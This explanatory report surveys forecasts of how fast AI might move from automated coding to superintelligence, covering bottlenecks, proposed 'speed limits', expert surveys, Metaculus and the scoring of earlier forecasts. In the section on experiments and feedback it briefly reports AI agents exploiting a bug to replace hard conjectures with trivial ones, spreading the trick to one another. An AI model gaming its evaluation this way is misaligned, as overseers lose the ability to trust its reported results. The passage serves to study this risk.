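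However, better software might advance AI through several capability levels before the supply of chips matters. If going from SAR to ASI takes a year, a slowdown in building data centers will hardly affect it. Supply limits could make the later transitions much longer, but only if research on a nearly fixed stock of chips can't keep AI progress accelerating.

Data may also run short. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. However, developers can have a model use extra computing power to improve its answers, then train the next model on the best ones. They can also let AI practice in simulations. These methods work best where a good simulator or an automatic check exists, as in programming. Many other fields have neither, so a data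 shortage would slow the step from SAR to TED-AI more than the step from AC to SAR.

Research also tends to get harder. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. They suggest that the rising difficulty may therefore be only a minor friction, but their argument covers the thinking part of research and not the experiments.

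### Experiments and real-world feedback

An AI can propose a new drug or chip design in minutes, but testing the drug on living cells or manufacturing the chip takes longer. If AI has to learn from physical experiments to surpass human experts, the speed of those experiments could limit how fast it improves, no matter how many copies are running.

A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech found this pattern in present-day science. It drew on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The surveyed researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast in a 40-hour week. Nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI was helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere (Hall, *Why AI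 is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

Physical delays slow AI research less than other research, because most of its experiments run on computers. They should therefore have little effect on the step from AC to SAR, apart from limiting the supply of chips. They also affect the arrival of TED-AI less than one might expect, because an AI can match the best doctor at planning a clinical trial even if the trial takes just as long to run.

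How much physical delays postpone ASI depends on how ASI is defined. Genewein and colleagues set a one-year limit for an ASI. If a medical question takes a three-year trial to answer, no system could meet that limit, however intelligent it is. A forecaster who counts such questions will put ASI much later than one who counts only cognitive work.

Feedback could also become scarce in purely digital research. Developers need to measure whether a new model is better than the last, and this gets harder once the models surpass the people who judge them. If the measure is poor, AI strongly optimized for a higher score may find ways to raise it without improving.

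Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. The experimenters thought that AI referees with real powers could have contained the cheating, but nobody has shown that this would work for systems far above human level. Such cheating would mainly lengthen the path beyond SAR, where people can no longer reliably check the research.

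### Slow adoption

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on a 2025 paper with Sayash Kapoor, divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is an innovation because it turns the invention into a product. Diffusion begins when individuals build simple apps with such products, and continues as people and organizations change how they work.

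Each stage takes time, and tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They compare it to electricity, which brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned their buildings and production around electric motors.

Kapoor and Narayanan still held this view in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization to study what limits AI's impact. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They see that as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, not as proof that medicine can't speed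 up.

Their argument is mostly about AI's effects, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of a quick transition from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project would count an AI as TED-AI even if no employer had ever used it. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals or courts adopt AI, so slow adoption could delay a SAR only a little.

Adoption can still affect capabilities indirectly. If customers are slow to find profitable uses for AI, developers will have less revenue to spend on chips and will learn less about the kinds of work their models do badly. Both effects would lengthen the later transitions if progress depended on outside money and data. But many people who expect a fast takeoff think a superintelligence could itself overcome most obstacles to adoption. Kapoor and colleagues regard this view as technological determinism, and evidence from present-day AI can't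 settle the question.

### Deliberate slowing

Governments and companies could also decide to lengthen a transition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

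The AI speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As a first step, Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

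*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait would add very roughly one and a half to three months between SAR and TED-AI. The total delay is less than one full wait per model because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

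A fixed wait does more to slow a fast takeoff than a slow one, because more progress could have been made in the same time. If the newest model makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, 90 days of research with its help produce as much progress as half a year without AI. At the 25-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a SAR, 90 days produce as much as about six years without AI.

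Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies from January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might get around such a rule with a series of upgrades, each too small to count.

Delaying a single training run would do much less. Anthropic has postponed one, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the model, delaying such a run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

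Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree on it. Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will coordinate like this, since each fears falling behind. They add that a serious accident could change what voters and governments will accept.

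Unlike the other obstacles, a political decision to slow AI could lengthen any transition by any amount, if governments can enforce it. Trends in AI capabilities cannot show how likely that is. Forecasters who leave out deliberate slowing, as the AI Futures Project did in November, are forecasting how fast AI could advance if nobody chose to slow it.

### The case for several decades

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) combines several of the obstacles above. It is the best-known argument for long timelines from someone who works closely with the data. Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI.

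Erdil argues that AI's share of the economy was still tiny, so even rapid growth would take many years to replace most human labor. AI's success at mathematics and code may also be weak evidence that it can do the rest of a job. Perception and acting in the world evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning, so those skills may be harder to reproduce even though people find them easy. Erdil also doubts that AI research could speed up enormously without a matching increase in chips for experiments and in data from real use.

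If all of this is right, developers who had automated AI research would still need to deploy AI widely, earn money from it, build more data centers and collect more data, and repeat this cycle many times before reaching ASI. The step from SAR to TED-AI would take as long as this build-up in the wider economy.

Events since 2025 have weakened parts of the case for slow transitions. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year, the Remote Labor Index has risen sharply, and METR found that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. None of this shows that software alone can sustain the acceleration. Anthropic's chip supply was still growing, and a doubling is far smaller than the speed-ups of 25-fold or more in the fastest forecasts.

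Erdil, the leading defender of the multi-decade case, has also come to expect automation sooner. In 2025, Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was around 2045. By the November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and Erdil gave a substantial chance to a very fast transition.

### Where the two sides disagree

Forecasters who expect the later transitions to take months are often answering different questions from those who expect decades. The table separates the questions that evidence about AI could settle from those that depend on definitions or politics.

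| Question | What it concerns | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a level count once AI can do the work, or only once people use it? | The scale | A clear definition; no evidence can decide it |
| Can better software keep speeding up research with few additional chips? | The feedback | The pace of research at a company that is short of chips |
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to judgment? | A friction | Repeated tests on open-ended research and real jobs |
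| How much must AI learn from physical experiments? | A friction | Its progress in fields without good simulators |
| Will governments slow development? | A friction | Laws, agreements and whether companies comply |
| How fast will organizations change? | Effects on the economy | Productivity, employment and adoption outside AI companies |

Kapoor and colleagues could be right about the last question even if TED-AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may. Businesses might take many years to reorganize around systems that could already do most of their work.

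Erdil and Lifland disagree especially about whether a SAR could acquire the remaining skills while working only inside the AI company. The time from SAR to TED-AI would be the clearest test of their views, but it can't be measured until a SAR exists. Until then, the best evidence is whether each new model improves as quickly at open-ended work as at tasks that a program can grade.

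## What surveys and prediction markets say about transition times

Since 2012 researchers have asked AI experts and forecasters how long they expect the later transitions to take. The most useful questions are directly about the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Other surveys collect only the expected dates of two milestones, and working out the gap from those dates is much less reliable.

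### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

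The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, which implies a median transition time between 2 and 30 years. The last column of the table gives a more specific estimate, based on a lognormal curve drawn through each pair of answers. This estimate is rough because respondents weren't asked for it.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
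| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 25 years |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 12 years |

The overall result of Müller and Bostrom's survey depends heavily on who replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from the AGI conferences. People at those conferences had chosen to work on general intelligence, and they were also the most willing to reply. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the median probability the most-cited authors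 gave for this was 50%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

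In the next question reproduced in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist. They estimated the chance that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years. "Vastly better" here means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI no more capable than the first HLMI could count if it cost far less to run.

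| Survey | Answers to this question | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Median date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their median answers about what would follow stayed the same. Those answers are round numbers, though, and could hide a small shift.

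The same lognormal method gives an implied median of 30 years for the 2016 survey and 19 years for the later ones. Both are much longer than fast-takeoff forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that the transition from an Automated Coder to ASI would take less than three years, even though an Automated Coder is well below HLMI. But the researchers' latest answers in the table date from October 2023, three years before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

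AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely HLMI was to dramatically speed up technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. A third group judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct. The two groups roughly agreed, since a lognormal curve through the 20% and 80% answers gives about 39% at five years, just below that range.

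AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title indicates that expected dates have moved earlier again.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions but, unlike a prediction market, doesn't have them bet money. Matthew Barnett asked how many months would pass between the first "weak AGI" and the first "superintelligent oracle", a system that answers questions (*After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2020). Another user, casens, later asked the same about the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2021).

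| End point | Date of the estimate | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | Late 2024 | 283 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI | Mid-2025 | 320 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months |
| Superintelligent AI | Late October 2025 | 332 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months |
| Superintelligent oracle | Late 2024 | 231 | 19.7 months | 4.5 to 119 months |
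| Superintelligent oracle | Late October 2025 | 240 | 22.4 months | 5.0 to 159 months |

Over that year, the median for casens's question fell by about nine months, while the median for Barnett's rose by about three. Neither median shows a clear trend, but both forecasts have a very long tail. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 12.1% chance that superintelligence would take more than 600 months (50 years) to follow weak AGI.

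Metaculus users expect a much faster transition than the researchers do. Interpolating between the figures for October 2025 gives a little over a 40% chance of superintelligence within two years, compared with 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. The gap is harder to explain because weak AGI is a lower starting point than AI that beats people at every task, so the Metaculus transition should take longer. People who choose to answer questions about AGI on a forecasting site may resemble the AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who also expected the fastest progress.

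The two Metaculus forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent. A superintelligent AI could presumably act as an oracle, so an oracle should not take longer to arrive than superintelligent AI. The medians fit this order, but the upper quartile is 159 months for the oracle and 135 for superintelligent AI. Different people answered the two questions, and some may not have updated their forecasts for years.

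Metaculus users have forecast separate dates for weak and general AI. In October 2025, their median forecast for the first general AI system was June 2033, with an interquartile range of October 2028 to June 2045. The title of an older forum post, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, suggests a gap of eight years between them. That is more than twice the direct estimates of the time from weak AGI all the way to superintelligence. Some of the conflict may come from comparing forecasts made at different times. Also, some Metaculus definitions of AGI include robotics, as Sarma and colleagues note, and an AI could become superintelligent at cognitive work before it met that requirement.

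### The 69-year gap

The best-known transition time inferred from two dates is 69 years, the gap between the median forecasts for HLMI (2047) and "full automation of labor" (2116) in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Taken literally, the definitions leave almost nothing to do between these two levels. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the gap was even wider in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

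The 69-year wait is the difference between two groups' median dates. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about tasks and 774 others about occupations, so no respondent predicted the wait itself. The difference also depends on the probability chosen. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculates the results and puts the dates for an 80% chance at 2110 and 2843, more than 700 years apart. Even if the same people had answered both questions, subtracting one median date from the other wouldn't have given their median transition time.

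Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, but differences in the questions could have contributed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the people asked about occupations gave a date for all of them, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them think of obstacles. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

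Some respondents may have given the date when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This mistake is easy to make, and even Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

AI Impacts estimated the date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This suggests that the later date depends more on how AI Impacts asked the question, though it doesn't show that the earlier date is right.

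Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the answers removes the supposed transition between the two. This is reasonable for a headline date, but it also averages over a disagreement that nobody has explained.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

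The form of a question can also change the answer. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked how likely the milestone was within each. Adamczewski reports the median answers before any curve-fitting.

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
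| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Survey respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing said in 20 years. Others were asked how likely HLMI was by given dates, and they put the chance at 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two groups' 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. It doesn't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so it weights both equally.

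The format of the question may also affect answers to the direct questions about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both asked for the probability of a transition within 2 years and within 30 years. Asking for probabilities at fixed years produces later dates for HLMI, so asking for the number of years until a 50% chance might have produced shorter transition times. Metaculus users answer in months, which could be another reason why their transition is shorter.

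Wording can have a far larger effect when probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. According to Grace and colleagues, the people in that study were college graduates, and AI researchers might be less easily swayed. A median of 10% for a two-year transition is also much less extreme than 1 in 15 million. Still, a planner shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 10% and 20%.

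### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by scoring in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

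Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the last two figures by 80% gives unconditional chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the experts' unconditional median around 2057.

The condition also adds a delay of unknown length, because panelists have to predict when their colleagues will agree that a system is AGI. A company could have the system for some time before selling it, and the panel could take longer still to recognize it. This makes the forecast hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which doesn't require a product on the market or a vote.

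In the same round of questions, panelists also forecast when AI would reach a lower milestone, succeeding at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

| Group | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | AGI, on the panel's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |

In both groups, the median dates for eight-hour tasks and AGI are about twenty years apart. If METR's trend continued at its pace since 2023, going from 8-hour to 2,000-hour tasks would take eight doublings, or about three years. The panel evidently expects most of the difficulty to lie in what software tests don't measure. Panelists weren't asked how long AGI would take after eight-hour tasks, so the twenty years are only a rough guide to that gap. If AI masters eight-hour tasks well before 2030, panelists might move their AGI date earlier by the same amount,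 or keep the date and accept a longer gap.

The panel also considered three levels of progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. Experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, leaving about half for moderate. These figures are the shares of panelists they expected to later choose each description, not the probabilities of each outcome. Someone certain of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

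### Checking several levels against each other

A survey can reveal more about transitions when it asks the same people about several levels. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks AI could do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5%, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. For a 50% chance of reaching 90%, the median estimate was 25 years, and for 99% it was 50 years.

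The last step, from 90% to 99%, covers only nine percentage points but takes 25 years, ten years longer than the step from 60% to 90%. In both steps, though, the share that AI can't do halves about every seven and a half years. It falls from 40% to 10% in the earlier step, which is two halvings in 15 years, and from 10% to 1% in the last step, which is 3.3 halvings in 25 years.

These answers allow for little feedback from AI research, which would make the later halvings faster. In Davidson's simulations for Open Philanthropy, AI takes a median of about three years to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. The survey included physical work, which explains some of the difference, but respondents also seem to have expected the pace to stay roughly constant.

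Other answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are harder to reconcile. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to beat people at every task. Since people sometimes solve such problems, AI should be able to solve one by the time it beats people at every task. As with tasks and occupations, different groups of people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent.

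Researchers also disagree more widely than the medians suggest. Adamczewski estimates that the middle half of researchers put the probability of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Opinion is almost as divided on the feedback itself. When AI Impacts asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly right, 29% of respondents chose above 60%, 24% chose about even odds, and 47% chose 40% or less. A sizable minority of AI researchers therefore expect a short transition.

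More answers of this kind would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't explain it. Explaining it requires asking forecasters to assume that AI has reached a specific lower level and predict what would follow. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters supposed that AI had matched top human researchers in tests of AI research, then forecast whether progress would become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people can't represent the field, but the question isolates the step on which fast and slow takeoff forecasts differ most.

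## How forecasts of these transitions have fared

AI has already passed many of the milestones that forecasters were predicting in 2024 and 2025, so anyone can compare those predictions with what happened. Nobody can do this yet for levels beyond human ability. A forecaster might correctly predict when AI reaches a level, how long it takes to reach the next, or how fast a score rises, without necessarily getting the others right.

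### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with 18 months of results. Many of the numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. He also graded the predictions in his own March 2025 article, using his judgment because they were informal.

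| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
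| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it. Todd found that developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, and calls these forecasts only a little too optimistic. The delay was usually a year at most, but that could triple the wait. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something predicted to take five years could take 15.

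Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were both far off, although he had expected faster progress than most of the panel. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

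The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

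Most of the questions in Todd's comparison concern tests that a program can grade, where AI has improved fastest. On questions about the wider economy, forecasters who expected little change were right. Open Philanthropy published an earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, with similar results. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

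Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes forecasters as a group look more conservative than they were. Progress can overtake a slow forecast at any time, but a forecast that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its deadline passes. Several of the forecasts ran to the end of 2026, and Todd wrote in October. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, was still open, though it may turn out too high.

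The forecast misses aren't independent. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue can all turn out too slow for that same reason, so five such misses might reflect little more than one wrong guess about the trend.

The verdict depends on the questions and the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which scores high-profile public predictions, reverses Todd's conclusion. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and the other four were all too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter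 than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their high profile are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they help explain why so many people think AI has been overhyped.

### Dates, transition times and rates

Todd forecast that the FrontierMath score would take three to four years to rise from 32% to 97%. It actually rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, to account for the slightly narrower range, progress was three to four times as fast as he forecast.

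The first of these dates was about a year too late. If Todd had corrected only that date at the end of 2025 and kept the transition time, his date for 97% would have moved from 2030 to 2029, which was still far too late. When a level arrives early, forecasters should therefore also ask whether the next transition will be shorter.

Rates are easier to score than dates because some measurement errors cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that errors that change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 hardly affect the doubling time. But a forecaster who follows many measures has to combine them, and the result depends on the method. In their February 2026 grading of the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 58–66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred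 the lower figures, but revised their estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August after getting more data.

A combined figure can also hide large differences between its components. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, while benchmark scores and data center construction raised the average. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal probably reflects both real acceleration and better measurement, in unknown proportions.

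Other measures still conflict, with revenue ahead of the scenario and time horizons behind it. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But by Naam's comparison, the scenario's time horizon at 80% reliability was more than 100 times as long as the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own work.

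Lifland and Kokotajlo also converted the February pace into dates. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. The start date extends a measured trend, but the duration also assumes that the takeoff, which nobody has observed, will fall behind the scenario by the same proportion.

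### How one group's forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts often enough to show what causes them to change. The milestones in the table vary because the group replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with the easier Automated Coder (AC), and because its November update focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
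|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | SC in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | AC in 2030 | AC in mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | New data, and a lower target for AC |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Little change, despite new methods |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's data from Anthropic |

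Even in April 2025, the year in the scenario's title was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

The December 2025 revision came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for full coding automation moved back almost five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. If the old model's time horizon is set to grow at a steady exponential rate, the difference is a little over three years.

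| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | About 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. The largest change came from fixing the old model's omission of the rising difficulty of research and a bug that overstated how much AI was already helping. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal, with finding problems in the old forecast.

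Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's. In April 2025 the model gave a median of December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he expected it to contain unknown mistakes. The model did contain mistakes, but if a SAR arrives in 2027, as the group now expects, the uncorrected model's forecast will still have been closer to the true date than either Lifland's 2030 or the corrected model's forecast.

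The forecasts changed in April 2026 mostly because of new data. METR's updated test and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. AI Futures Project also gave some weight to AI company researchers, who kept predicting automation even sooner than the group did. About a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month change came from his judgment that an AC would need a shorter time horizon than he had thought.

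The August update added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue, and the three methods agreed closely, which left Lifland and colleagues feeling "somewhat more confident". They also changed the takeoff part of the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They made this change without new measurements of a takeoff, since none exist. The group still revises its transition times mainly because it has thought harder about the model, while its dates for the lower levels depend increasingly on data.

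### The speed-up the model didn't expect

Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the model's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November.

In an analysis they call highly preliminary, Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and missing parts of the model as possible sources of error. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the AC level. If the model only underestimated how much good coding helps research, the path from SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) might take as long as previously forecast, because it depends mainly on research taste. But if the model underestimated how fast AI's research taste improves, every later transition should be shorter too.

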